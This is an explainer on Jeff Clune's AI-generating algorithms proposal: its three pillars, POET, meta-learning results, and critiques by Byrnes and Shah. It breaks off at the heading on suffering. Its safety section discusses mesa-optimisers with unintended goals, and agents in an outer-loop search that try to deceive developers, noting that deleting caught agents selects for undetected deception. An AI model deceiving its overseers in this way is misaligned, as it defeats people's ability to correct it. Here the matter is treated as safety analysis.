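# Jeff Clune's AI-generating algorithms (AI-GA) proposal

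## The 2019 argument: learn general AI instead of building it by hand

An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, is an algorithm that learns how to produce general artificial intelligence, starting from little. The computer scientist Jeff Clune introduced the term in *AI-GAs* (2019), a position paper posted on 27 May 2019 and revised on 1 February 2020. By "general AI" he means, roughly, AI as smart as humans or smarter, and he declines to define it more closely. He argues that an algorithm that learns how to make such AI may produce it sooner than researchers who design its parts one by one and then try to join them. He also thinks the learned route is more dangerous.

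When he wrote the paper, Clune was an associate professor at the University of Wyoming and a founding member and senior research manager of Uber AI Labs, according to his CV. He and his colleagues set up the lab after the ride-hailing company Uber bought their start-up, Geometric Intelligence. Judging by his papers from those years, the lab worked on genetic algorithms for training neural networks, networks whose connections keep changing after training, and POET, a 2019 algorithm that simultaneously creates obstacle courses and agents that solve them.

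### Learning inside learning

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called its weight. A learning algorithm sets the weights. It usually starts with random ones, measures how wrong the network's output is on some examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Reinforcement learning doesn't need correct answers to copy. An agent, such as a simulated robot, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more frequent. In both cases, people normally choose everything else: the network's layout (its architecture), the learning algorithm and the tasks.

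Clune wants algorithms to learn those as well, which takes two nested loops. In his example of animals, the inner loop is a lifetime and the outer loop is evolution. During its life an animal learns where to find food and what to avoid, and its brain changes while its genes stay the same. Over many generations natural selection changes the genes, and with them the kind of brain that does the learning. In a computer, the outer loop produces a learner, the inner loop trains it on a task, and the outer loop uses the result to produce a better one. Even a very slow and wasteful outer loop can produce a learner that masters a new task from a few examples, as evolution did with humans. But each step of the outer loop requires at least one run of the inner loop, which may be long for a capable learner.

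### The manual path

Clune calls the usual approach the manual path and divides it into two phases. In the first, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence. He lists several dozen candidates but calls the list very partial, and nobody knows how many blocks are still missing. The candidates include convolution (applying the same small pattern detector at every position in an image), attention mechanisms, writeable memory, planning algorithms, causal reasoning and theory of mind. According to Clune, most machine-learning papers introduce or refine one such block.

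In the second phase, researchers have to combine the right version of every block into a single working machine. Clune complains that they rarely mention this phase, although the first is of little use for building general AI without it. He gives three reasons to expect difficulty. First, there are many possible combinations. Thirty blocks, each either included or left out, can be combined in about a billion ways. Second, the blocks interact. A memory module that works well with some components may fail with others, so an engineer can learn little about the whole machine from a good result for one block on its own. Third, a system of dozens or hundreds of learned parts, most of them opaque, would be very hard to debug because nobody could easily tell which part to adjust when it failed. The successful attempts Clune cites combined around six to thirteen blocks.

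Clune also sees a social obstacle. Science rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year, but phase two might need a very large team working for years or decades, like the Apollo programme. Even DeepMind and OpenAI, which were large, rich and openly aiming at general AI, mostly ran smaller teams on separate projects. He accepts that this could change once people think they have the building blocks.

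This argument depends on intelligence needing many parts. If it needs only a few, phase two becomes an ordinary engineering project, and much of the case against the manual path fails.

### Why learning might win

Clune's case for AI-GAs starts with the history of computer vision. Researchers first tried to program vision by hand, with poor results. Next they hand-coded only the feature detectors, such as the well-known HOG and SIFT, which describe a patch of an image by the directions of its edges, and used machine learning to recognise things from those features. From around 2012 they had enough data and computation to train networks directly on images, and the networks learned the features too. These systems performed better and carried over to a wide range of visual tasks. Clune finds the same sequence in speech, touch and translation.

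Clune expected learning to replace hand design next in machine learning itself, and he had some evidence. By 2019, algorithms that search for network architectures had set records on CIFAR and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that human designers had already worked on intensively.

The second part of the case concerns computation. In the March 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that use growing computation work best in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He also argued that knowledge researchers build in by hand helps at first but later holds a system back. His examples are chess (where massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997), Go, speech recognition and vision. Clune applies the lesson to AI-GAs, which would need extraordinary amounts of computation by 2019 standards but could easily use whatever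 became available.

Sutton's examples support his lesson less clearly than he suggests. Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, combined search with a great deal of expert chess knowledge. He also questions Sutton's word "ultimately", which is important for Clune's argument because a lesson about the long run cannot settle which of two approaches will produce general AI first. In addition, people invented all the winning methods on Sutton's list (deep search, self-play, statistical models of speech, convolutional networks). The record supports learning the content of a system, such as visual features. The claim that learning algorithms will also take over the design of learning algorithms is an extrapolation from that record, and its best support in 2019 was architecture search.

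Clune's remaining argument rests on biological evolution rather than on a trend. Darwinian evolution, which he calls "a remarkably unintelligent algorithm", began with the simplest replicators and eventually produced the human mind, so an algorithm can generate general intelligence. He considers this the only approach "that we are certain can work". He made the same point in an interview carried by UBC Computer Science (2021), the Vancouver department he had joined by then.

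### What counts as an AI-GA

The designers of an AI-GA supply some of its ingredients instead of starting from what Clune calls "a soup of atoms". These might include neural networks, populations of agents and separate niches for them to live in, but researchers would still have to find out which ingredients are enough. Clune bets that an AI-GA needs fewer ingredients than the manual path and that they are easier to combine. The algorithm would have to learn the rest through three lines of work, which he calls pillars: learning architectures, learning the learning algorithms, and generating the environments in which agents train.

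Clune objects to the label "evolutionary approach", which people kept giving AI-GAs despite his protests, because the outer loop could use gradient-based methods instead of evolutionary algorithms. He also feared that the label would lead the many machine-learning researchers who had rejected evolutionary methods to dismiss AI-GAs too.

A third route is the "mimic path", in which neuroscientists try to rebuild an animal brain in as much detail as possible. Clune's example is Henry Markram's Blue Brain project. Clune thinks this path is unlikely to produce general AI first, because researchers on it would simulate a whole column of the cortex even if a standard kind of network could do the same work. The path also depends on hard-to-build instruments for observing living brains.

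### How confident Clune was

In the body of the paper, Clune judges it more likely that AI-GAs will produce general AI first, but he says he is highly uncertain and grants that either path could get there first. In the abstract he describes the two paths as "roughly equally promising", and in the conclusion he says his overarching aim is not to show that one is better or faster. These statements are consistent if he put the odds for AI-GAs a little above even, though he never gives a number. In the abstract of his 2019 NeurIPS workshop talk, *How Meta-Learning Could Help Us Accomplish Our Grandest AI Ambitions*, he argues without these hedges that building AI-GAs is the fastest path to truly powerful AI.

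Much of Clune's uncertainty is about computation. He writes that if vastly more of it became available tomorrow, his confidence in AI-GAs would rise greatly. Because the manual path needed less computation, he expected it to produce more useful systems in the near to middle term, just as HOG and SIFT had before 2012. But he also saw an advantage for AI-GAs in that small teams could start work on them immediately, without waiting for a project on the scale of the Apollo programme.

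Clune argues that even someone who gives AI-GAs only a 1% to 5% chance of coming first should want a corresponding share of resources to go to them, provided that the benefits of reaching general AI sooner outweigh the risks of this route. He concludes that they do. He saw tens of thousands of researchers on the manual path and very few working on AI-GAs. This argument is much easier to accept than his forecast, since a reader can think the forecast is probably wrong and still agree that the field was neglected. But the right budget depends on what an extra researcher would achieve as well as on the odds of success, and if computation is the real bottleneck, extra researchers may achieve little until more of it is available.

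Clune also argues that building an AI-GA would be worthwhile even if the manual path produced general AI first, because it would show under what conditions a simple process gives rise to intelligence.

### What evolution's success leaves open

Evolution's success shows that general intelligence can be produced this way, but not that it can be done with a practical amount of computation. Clune himself writes of "unfathomable amounts of computation". In 2012, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman held that computers would need more than a century of progress at the pace of Moore's law to match the computation that went into the evolution of intelligence, according to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum. If computing power doubles every two years, a century brings fifty doublings, which is an increase by a factor of about a million billion.

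Clune answers that researchers can abstract evolution instead of repeating it in full, by working out what role environments played in producing complexity and programming that role directly. He predicts that this will "shave orders of magnitude off the total amount of compute required". He does not say how many orders of magnitude an AI-GA must save, or how many any known technique had already saved. On Bostrom and Shulman's scale, saving three or four orders of magnitude would still leave most of the gap.

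Later attempts to measure the gap have not settled it. Ajeya Cotra's influential report on AI timelines includes an "evolution anchor", a rough upper bound equal to the computation performed in all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans. Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, thinks the estimate could be out by many orders of magnitude. The anchor counts only brains, and an AI-GA would also need computation to simulate the world its agents live in. Soon after Clune's paper appeared, Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, that he suspected the complexity of the real world had been crucial to evolution and that simulations would struggle to reach it. One reader replied that a good team could build a rich enough world, since a single person had written the core of the video game Minecraft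 in his spare time. That example covers the labour of writing a world but not the computation needed to run it for as many lifetimes as an outer loop requires.

The growth in available computation, at least, has favoured Clune's argument. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) cites a finding that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, a measure that includes spending, chip prices and the length of training runs.

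Evolution is also weaker evidence than it looks because of a selection effect that Bostrom and Shulman analysed. Any being that asks how intelligence arose must live on a planet where it did, so people would observe a success on Earth whether evolution produces intelligence on most suitable planets or on one in a trillion. A faithful copy of the process might therefore need an enormous number of attempts, and people cannot tell how many from the one success they can see.

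### Can an outer loop design a learner?

In the March 2021 LessWrong post *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes makes a different argument against the idea. He never mentions Clune and instead singles out *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 safety paper. But the scenario he rejects closely resembles an AI-GA. In it, an automated outer search does most of the design work, people cannot tell how the resulting learner works, and that learner is the general AI, able to operate without the outer search.

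Byrnes's central argument is that the outer loop would gain far too little information to design a new learning algorithm. If every candidate learner must build its understanding of the world from scratch, he guesses that one run would take at least weeks or months, and he would not be surprised by more than a year. The outer loop can score a candidate only when its run ends. A team that waits a month for each result gets 120 results in ten years. If each result shows only whether the new version beat the old, the search gains at most 120 bits, or the answers to 120 yes-or-no questions. Byrnes's own estimate is dozens of bits. That is enough to tune a few settings in a learning algorithm that people designed. In practice, he thinks, the programmers would study each result, form hypotheses and run small tests, so they would be designing the algorithm themselves.

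He also responds to the historical trend, arguing that machines took over the design of vision features from people for a reason that does not apply to learning algorithms. Automated design suits algorithms that take little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers, which have to capture what trucks look like from every side. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and are based on a few general principles. He adds that a learner nobody understands would probably run far more slowly than one people designed, because neither programmers nor their software tools could match its operations to the hardware.

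Clune's paper supports a partial reply. The outer loop can get more information from each run than a final score. Some methods trace the effect of each design parameter through the whole learning process and compute a separate correction for each one, though this takes a lot of computation and memory. The outer loop can also start with simple tasks and short runs, and it can test many candidates in parallel, as evolution did. Byrnes considers one such shortcut, in which each new version inherits the knowledge of the last. He objects that people would then have to design how the system stores its knowledge, and therefore a large part of the system.

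So the disagreement depends on whether lessons from short, low-compute runs hold for long ones. If they do, an outer loop can collect a lot of information before it has to train a human-level learner. Otherwise, Byrnes's arithmetic applies, and abstraction would have to shorten the runs themselves. Neither author had evidence on this at the scale that matters. Quintin Pope observes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that developers do not train AI by running an outer optimiser over learners that start afresh each time. This is evidence against any forecast that developers would adopt the method on their own, but not against Clune's proposal that they start using it.

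### If the manual path turns out to be simple

Clune acknowledges that AI researchers might replace the long list of building blocks with a few basic principles, as physicists have more than once replaced complicated theories with a smaller, more elegant framework. If those principles are enough for a system to learn everything else, he writes, the result looks more like an AI-GA than like the manual path, and "true unification would validate" the AI-GA approach.

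That makes the thesis hard to refute. A manual path that stays complicated would confirm his warning about phase two, while one that becomes simple would count as a success for AI-GAs. Yet researchers could arrive at a simple recipe by hand. They could invent one architecture and one learning rule, collect the training data themselves, and let the network learn the rest, without using an outer loop or any of the three pillars. Large language models soon made this possibility more than hypothetical. Clune's remark conflates the claim that learned systems beat hand-built ones with the claim that an algorithm will learn to build the learner. The first was already widely accepted in 2019. The second is the distinctive one, and we can test it by asking who or what chose any general AI's architecture, learning algorithm and training tasks. If people chose all three, the manual path got there first,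 even if the system has few parts.

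## The three pillars and how each was meant to work

By 2019 researchers had worked for decades on the first two of Clune's pillars, meta-learning architectures and meta-learning the learning algorithms. They had done very little work on the third, generating environments, which Clune considered the hardest and the most likely to lead to historic discoveries.

### Pillar one: searching for architectures

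In an architecture search, a program proposes a layout for a network, trains a network with that layout, measures its accuracy and uses the result to decide what to try next. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, did this with an evolutionary algorithm and a population of 100 trained networks. In each round, their program drew 25 networks at random, copied the layout of the most accurate one and made a small random change, such as rewiring a connection or swapping an operation. It trained the new network, added it to the population and removed the oldest one, regardless of its accuracy, so that the search did not settle on one design too early. The program trained and tested 20,000 networks in about a week on 450 graphics processors. The researchers then enlarged the best layouts by hand and trained them for longer. The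 largest reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time.

Clune cited records like this one in his case for learning, but they have since been beaten, and the searches behind them were narrow. Real and colleagues fixed the overall structure of the network and gave the program a short list of permitted operations, mostly kinds of convolution and pooling. The program could find a better arrangement of these parts, but it could not have invented convolution, which is the sort of discovery Clune wanted from this pillar. Newer searches use language models to propose the designs. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents run 1,773 experiments on linear attention, a variant of the attention mechanism in language models that needs less computation. The agents found 105 state-of-the-art architectures.

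### Pillar two: learning the learning algorithm

Clune divides this work into two families. In the first, people keep an ordinary learning rule, gradient descent, and the outer loop learns the weights from which it starts. The best-known method is MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. Let θ be the starting weights and Lᵢ(θ) the network's error on task i. The inner loop takes one learning step on each task:

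θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here ∇Lᵢ(θ) is the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises the error fastest. The number α sets the size of the step, and θᵢ′ are the weights after the step. The outer loop tests each adapted network on new examples from its task and then corrects the starting weights:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

The sum is over a batch of tasks, β is the outer step size, and this gradient is with respect to θ, not θᵢ′. The algorithm therefore has to compute how small changes to the starting weights would affect the result of learning. The starting weights it finds may do poorly on every task before training, as long as a few gradient steps make them good at any one task.

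The second family replaces gradient descent in the inner loop with a recurrent network, which feeds its own activations (the current outputs of its units) back into itself and so carries information from one moment to the next. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) let such a network play several episodes of an unfamiliar task without resetting its activations in between. The network receives its observations, actions and rewards as input, and its weights stay fixed throughout the episodes. A slow, conventional reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the weights. Over training, the weights come to encode a learning algorithm, while the activations hold what that algorithm has learned so far about the current task. On small problems, the trained RL² network performed almost as well as human-designed algorithms with optimality guarantees. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement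 Learning* (2026), a survey, explains that these networks learn to explore because training rewards the total over all the episodes, which favors investigating early and using the findings later.

In theory, both families can represent any learning algorithm. Clune liked the second family partly because it resembles evolution producing a brain, and partly because it might find a better learning algorithm than any people have written. But the theory doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

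### Connections that learn

Researchers must also choose what Clune calls the materials of a learner. A standard recurrent network can store what it learns during its lifetime only in its activations. Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Differentiable plasticity*, let the connections store information as well. At time t, each connection has the strength

w + αH(t)

where w is a fixed weight, H(t) is a changing trace and α now stands for how much the trace counts. The trace starts each lifetime at zero and follows a version of Hebb's rule, often summarised as "neurons that fire together, wire together":

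H(t+1) = η × (activity of first neuron × activity of second neuron) + (1 − η) × H(t)

The number η sets how fast new activity replaces old. Between lifetimes, gradient descent adjusts w, α and η, and so determines which connections can learn and how strongly.

Miconi and colleagues tested this on a memory task in which a network sees two patterns of 50 bits and must later complete one of them from half its bits. A plastic network with 51 neurons got its error below 1% within 2,000 episodes. An LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, needed about 500,000 episodes and 2,050 neurons, and still made some errors. The researchers acknowledge that the task suits plastic networks unusually well, so the 250-fold difference is weak evidence about other problems.

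Neuromodulation adds neurons whose output controls how much the network's connections change as it learns. *Backpropamine* (2020) describes a way to train such networks by gradient descent. Clune hoped that neuromodulation would help with catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to overwrite old skills as it learns new ones. A network that recognises its current task could switch learning on only in the relevant part.

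In *Learning to Continually Learn*, Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020) tried a version of this called ANML. One network classifies images, while a second takes the same image as input and multiplies the first network's internal activations by numbers between 0 and 1. Suppressing an activation also weakens the learning signal that passes through it, so the second network controls both which parts of the first are used and which parts change. In training, the inner loop made 20 updates on one handwritten character. The outer loop then measured the error on that character and on 64 random images of other characters, and adjusted both networks to reduce it. Including the other characters penalised forgetting.

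After this training, ANML learned 600 new characters in sequence, from 15 images each, which took 9,000 updates. It then classified 63.8% of unseen images of those characters correctly. The best earlier method reached 18.2%, or 44.2% in a variant that adjusted fewer weights. When ANML saw the same images in shuffled order, which removes the forgetting problem, it reached 71%, so learning in sequence lowered its accuracy by only about seven percentage points.

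The "600 sequential tasks" that Clune reports are therefore 600 characters from one collection, not 600 different skills. People also designed the two-network layout, but the outer loop learned how to use it. Still, the result bears on Steven Byrnes's objection that it is impractical for an outer loop to test learners over long lifetimes. Beaulieu and colleagues lacked the memory and stable gradients to train through thousands of updates, but in this small case, what the outer loop learned from 20-step runs carried over to a run 450 times as long.

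### Pillar three: why not simply reward intelligence?

Meta-learning requires researchers to choose the tasks on which the outer loop evaluates its learners. Clune wants to automate this choice too. An algorithm would generate the environments, define success in each, and present them in an order that suits the learner's current ability.

Clune thinks it is unrealistic to reward this environment generator for making its agents more intelligent, first because nobody has an agreed definition or measure of intelligence. Even with one, the reward would be sparse, which means it would give no guidance through most of the search. In an example he borrows from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, anyone who tried to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting for IQ scores would get nowhere, because every bacterium would score the same. The test would become informative only once something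 about as intelligent as a child existed.

The reward would probably also be deceptive, which Clune considers worse. A deceptive reward favours changes that lead to a dead end. Engineers paid for every small improvement in the speed of heating food would have refined the stove, whereas the microwave oven came out of work on radar. The steps towards an ambitious goal often don't resemble the goal, so a search that rewards resemblance discards them.

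Self-play avoids part of this problem. An agent trains against itself or its past versions, so its opponent improves as it does. This produced very strong players of Go and the video game Dota, and Clune accepts it as proof that automatically generated training can work. But only the opponent changes, while the rules and the physical setting stay as the programmers wrote them. An agent trained on Go will have no reason to invent a flying machine, however many games it plays.

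Clune separates two uses of an environment generator. In the target-task approach, people name a skill and the generator looks for training that produces it. He expects this to work when the learner already has most of what it needs. For general AI he prefers the open-ended approach, in which the algorithm keeps producing new challenges and agents that solve them, and general AI eventually appears as the solution to some of them. Evolution worked this way: gazelles created an opportunity for cheetahs, and cheetahs created one for the microbes that live inside them. Clune thinks nobody has to define intelligence beforehand, because people will recognize it when they see it.

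### Keeping many kinds of solution

An open-ended search needs variety, but random variety in a network's weights is mostly useless because countless different settings make a robot fall over immediately. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search instead rewards behaviour that differs from what the search has already found, and ignores the goal. On some deceptive problems, this reached the goal when pursuing it directly failed. Clune imagines a simulated San Francisco in which robots earn reward for reaching new places. To keep earning reward, they would have to learn to climb stairs, open doors and use lifts.

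Novelty alone puts no pressure on an agent to do anything well. Quality diversity algorithms add that pressure by dividing the possible solutions into niches and keeping the best in each. A search for walking robots might keep the fastest tall, thin robot, the fastest short, heavy one and so on. These algorithms also use goal switching, in which a changed copy of one niche's champion takes over another niche if it belongs there and beats the current champion. An approach that has stalled in one niche can thus be replaced by one that developed for a different purpose. Clune compares this to radar technology leading to the microwave oven.

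### How POET works

Quality diversity algorithms originally worked in a single fixed environment. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* also changes the environment. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) applied it to a simulated two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world. Each obstacle course has numerical settings for stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and ground roughness. A small neural network controls each walker, which earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. A walker solves a course when it reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

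POET starts with flat ground and one untrained agent, and then repeats this cycle:

1. It trains every agent for one step on its own course.
2. At intervals, it copies courses whose agents score at least 200 and randomly changes the obstacles in the copies.
3. It tests a copy of the parent course's agent on each new course. It keeps the course only if the agent scores between 50 and 300, so that the course is neither hopeless nor trivial, and gives priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones.
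4. It tries all current agents on the new course, both as they are and after one training step there. The best becomes the course's first agent if its score is still between 50 and 300.
5. At intervals, it also tries every agent on the other existing courses and replaces the resident agent wherever a visitor does better.

Suppose the agent on flat ground reaches 215. It has not solved its course, but the course can now have offspring. One copy gets stumps with heights between 0 and 0.4, the starting range in the experiment, and another gets gaps between 0 and 0.8 wide. If the agent scores 120 among the stumps and 20 among the gaps, POET keeps the first course and discards the second. The agent on the stump course trains until it passes 200, and then that course can have offspring too. A mutation of 0.2 might raise the upper limit for stumps to 0.6. (The scores in this example are invented,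 but the thresholds and obstacle sizes are those of the experiment.)

In one run, the agent on flat ground learned to shuffle along half-kneeling. A copy of it on a course with stumps kept tripping and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred this copy back to the flat course, where it developed a faster, upright walk and scored 349. With the same amount of further training on the flat course alone, the kneeling agent reached only 309.

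The main test compared POET with direct training. Wang and colleagues took three difficult courses that POET had created and solved, with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps. They then used the same optimiser to train new agents from scratch on each one. The best scores from five attempts on each course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below 230. The agents had learned to stop in front of obstacles because standing still avoided the penalty for falling.

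In a fairer comparison, one agent trained on a series of courses that gradually approached the target, with as much training as POET had used to reach it. This agent often solved the easiest group of targets but failed on the harder ones. Without transfers of agents between courses, POET solved none of the hardest group. Training on many courses at once and transferring agents between them therefore helped. The comparison shows that POET can solve courses that direct training can't. It doesn't show that POET is the better way to solve a given course, because every target came from POET's own successes and POET cannot aim at a course that someone else picks.

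It also needed a lot of computation for such a simple world. Each of the three main runs took about ten days on 256 processor cores. The algorithm has no fixed end point, but its courses can vary only in the listed obstacles, so no sequence of mutations will produce a door, a lake or a chessboard.

### Generated data and "Darwin Complete" worlds

To remove that limit, Clune proposed having a neural network generate the environments. *Generative Teaching Networks* (Such, Rawal and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea on image data. The generator turns random numbers and a label, such as "7", into an artificial training image. In the inner loop, a new learner with random weights trains on these images for a few steps (32 in the main experiment). The outer loop tests the learner on real images, traces its errors back through all its training steps, and adjusts the generator so that the next learner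 does better.

According to Clune, learners trained on the artificial images learned four times faster than those trained on real images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. He describes the artificial images as completely unrecognisable, but Such and colleagues report that the MNIST ones were often recognisable as digits, though not realistic, and that only those for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, were unrecognisable. By either account, images do not have to look realistic to train a network well.

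This pillar can also help the first. To judge 800 candidate architectures quickly, Such and colleagues used the artificial data, and found one with an error of 3.84% on CIFAR10 in 0.67 days of processor time. A search with real data took 10 days and reached 3.88%. But the generator had learned from thousands of real, labelled images, and it packed that existing information into a form that networks could learn from faster. This is the target-task approach, and it falls short of inventing new challenges.

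More ambitiously, Clune hopes for an encoding that can express any possible learning environment. He calls such an encoding Darwin Complete, by analogy with Turing-complete computers, which can run any program. Recurrent networks are Turing complete in theory, so a recurrent generator could in principle produce anything from a set of labelled pictures to a three-dimensional world with sound and smell. Clune concedes that such a generator may be too expressive to search, since nearly all the worlds it can represent might be useless.

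### What to reward the generator for

An open-ended generator needs some standard for a good environment. Clune calls what that standard should be a wide-open question and writes, "I do not have an answer". He tentatively proposes rewarding an environment if agents from earlier environments learn to do well in it faster than agents starting from scratch, and if the experienced agents make progress while they are in it.

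The first condition would exclude a world in which the agent has to memorise an arbitrary password, since nothing learned elsewhere would help. The second would exclude worlds the agent has already mastered and those where it makes no progress. Checking the first condition properly would require training a fresh agent in every candidate world for comparison, which POET avoids by using simple score limits. Clune also suggested rewarding agents that can handle many environments. He expected none of these ideas to simply work, and he withheld others because his group was still investigating them.

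Rohin Shah doubted that simulations could be complex enough, and thought that even Neural MMO, a game world in which many agents compete for food and water, fell far short. Clune's paper contains a partial answer, which is to give the generator access to the internet. It could then set tasks from real photographs, videos of people and animals, textbook problems and existing benchmarks, and so use the complexity of the real world without simulating it. This would also make the resulting AI better at understanding people and solving their problems. But evolution would be a weaker precedent for such a system, because evolution did not start with an enormous record of what intelligent beings had already done.

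Another reader, who shared most of Clune's aims, objected that he leaves the hardest part undefined. The proposal relies on a system that produces an endless variety of useful environments, and building that system may be as hard as building general AI. Clune suggests restricting the generator to worlds inside a physics simulator, which would shrink the search and keep the skills relevant to the real world. But this provides no way to choose among the remaining worlds, and it gives up some of the generality that Darwin Completeness was meant to provide. A better reply is that the niches that led to human intelligence arose through evolution without an intelligent designer, so a generator need not be intelligent itself, though this doesn't resolve the doubt about computation.

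## The safety and ethics section, and how safety researchers answered it

Clune devotes a section of his paper to the dangers his approach would add if the three pillars worked, leaving aside whether anyone should build general AI at all. He names four: an AI-GA could succeed suddenly, the resulting AI could have bad values, people might not understand it, and simulated creatures could suffer in the process. He then explains why he published the proposal despite these dangers.

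### Succeeding without noticing

An AI-GA is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process that leads to greater-than-human intelligence. Clune thinks such a process might need several ingredients at once. A laboratory could run its algorithm for years and get nothing interesting, then add one missing part and set off open-ended growth on the same machines. Its researchers might realize this only afterwards. Clune considers this unlikely any time soon and expects signs of progress first, but he doesn't rule out a large jump when nobody thinks an AI-GA is near.

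He contrasts this with ordinary training, saying that no amount of computation spent on recognising images, playing Go or generating text will suddenly make a system sentient. Nobody can yet test that claim. A similar claim about ability would now look wrong, because training on text has since produced the most general AI systems that exist, although this took several years and people could watch the systems improve.

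Readers of Rohin Shah's 2019 review in the Alignment Newsletter discussed how suddenly an AI-GA might succeed. One noted that an AI-GA needs far more computation to find a learner than to run it, so its owner could switch the machines from searching to running copies. If the search had been training 10,000 candidates at a time (an invented figure), the owner could soon run about 10,000 copies of the winner. A reply suggested that the winner might be so weak that all those copies would barely earn enough to cover their running costs. Surplus hardware would therefore multiply the effect of a useful system, but it doesn't guarantee a jump in what any one system can do.

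In a related discussion of architecture search, one participant argued that jumps are unlikely because nearly general designs are easier to find than general ones. If a search costing $1 billion finds general AI, one costing $100 million should already have found something close. This argument holds if results improve steadily with the budget. In Clune's scenario they don't, because the search lacks an ingredient that more money won't supply. POET depends on transfers between courses, which is a very small precedent for his view.

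In a conversation summarised in issue 80 of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, even without extra work by people who focus on the long-term future. He expected progress to be gradual, so researchers would see problems in advance and fix them. Assuming a sudden jump instead, he put the chance of doom at 70%, though he was much less confident in that estimate. His general optimism therefore does not extend to an AI-GA that takes off in the way Clune feared.

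### Values that nobody chose

Clune thinks people have less control over an AI's values when an algorithm produces it than when they build it piece by piece. Worse, the conditions most likely to produce general AI might also produce dangerous values. If a researcher copied evolution closely by making agents compete to survive, violence, jealousy and deception could spread because they help agents win. This could happen without the researcher intending it, since learning algorithms routinely find strategies that surprise their designers. Clune also worries that some organisation will use brutal competition if it is the faster route to general AI, or if people believe it is.

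Researchers can avoid worlds where agents fight each other, as POET does with its walkers. But a peaceful world doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour, and the directly trained walkers learned to stand still. Giving the environment generator internet access, as Clune suggests, would help agents understand people, but an agent can understand what people value without caring about it, as con artists do.

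Shah called AI-GAs a natural agenda to pursue, especially given the growth of computation. But he also saw in them a problem that safety researchers had recently named mesa-optimisation. Training adjusts a network until it scores well, and the resulting network may itself be an optimiser, which compares possible actions and picks those that serve some goal. Training rewards the network's behaviour, whatever goal lies behind it. Suppose an agent learns to leave mazes in which every exit is green. It may be looking for exits or for green things, and its scores will be the same until it meets a red exit. Safety researchers feared that such inner optimisers would arise by accident, and Shah thought AI-GAs differed only in aiming to produce a powerful one deliberately.

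The parallel fits agents, such as the trained RL² network, much better than it fits the image classifier ANML. ANML takes no actions, so it's hard to see what goal it could pursue. The RL² network does act, and we can't tell from its scores alone whether it is pursuing the reward or something that happened to accompany the reward in training.

The manual path may not avoid the problem. In the same Alignment Newsletter conversation, Shah gave a 70% chance that general AI would be something like a mesa-optimiser if it arrived within 20 years through essentially current techniques. He reasoned that gradient descent is a weak optimiser, so a system that learns from as few examples as a human does will need to have learned a better one. Clune wants an outer loop for much the same reason. If Shah is right, developers on the manual path may build an inner optimiser without meaning to, whereas AI-GA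 researchers would at least know they had one.

Shah regretted that the paper offers no ideas for reducing these risks. The criticism is fair, because Clune suggests no specific safety techniques. He does call for investment in safety research specific to AI-GAs and for constant contact between AI-GA and safety researchers, and he wants AI-GA researchers to do safety work themselves.

One commenter on Shah's review could not fit AI-GAs into any of the "success stories" then under discussion, which were accounts of how advanced AI might turn out well. Another commenter replied that they were also pessimistic about the paper's scenario, mostly because of its sudden jump, but thought gradual progress was more likely. In that case, the search would produce better and better learning algorithms until one of them tried to deceive people and failed. Developers could then fix the problem, abandon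 the approach or use only less capable systems. This might fit the "interim quality-of-life improver" story, in which limited AI helps cure diseases and solve scientific problems while people work out how to build something more powerful safely.

For this to work, the failed deception has to come before a successful one, and developers have to respond correctly. The obvious response in an outer loop is to delete the agent that was caught and continue the search. Doing this often enough selects for agents that deceive without getting caught. Developers would instead have to change the conditions that rewarded deception, so they would need to know what those conditions were.

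### A larger black box

Clune expects the manual path to give researchers a better idea of what each module does and why, because people understand a machine better if they can build it. An AI-GA would more likely produce one very large black box. He concedes that the difference may not matter in the end, since the neural networks of 2019 were already very hard to understand, and once they are much larger, both paths may lead to systems that nobody can follow. He adds that researchers may eventually work out how such a system functions, but for safety it is critical that they understand it at about the time it becomes powerful.

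*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives a reason to think the difference would matter. Tools for interpreting neural networks often suit a particular architecture and need a lot of manual analysis. Researchers who keep using one architecture can improve their tools for years, but an algorithm that invents architectures could suddenly make those tools useless. Neuroscientists face a similar problem with the brain, which they have not yet reverse-engineered. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore want methods that can analyse an unfamiliar architecture automatically, though they admit the task is hard even to define. The problem is smaller for searches like that of Real and colleagues, which only rearranged familiar parts.

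Shah was more hopeful about AI in general. According to the Alignment Newsletter, he guessed that systems would become easier to interpret as they began to use the same concepts as humans, at least until they were far more intelligent than people. This might hold for an AI-GA that draws on human text and images, but there is less reason to expect it of agents trained only in invented worlds, where they may have had no use for human concepts.

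### Suffering during the search

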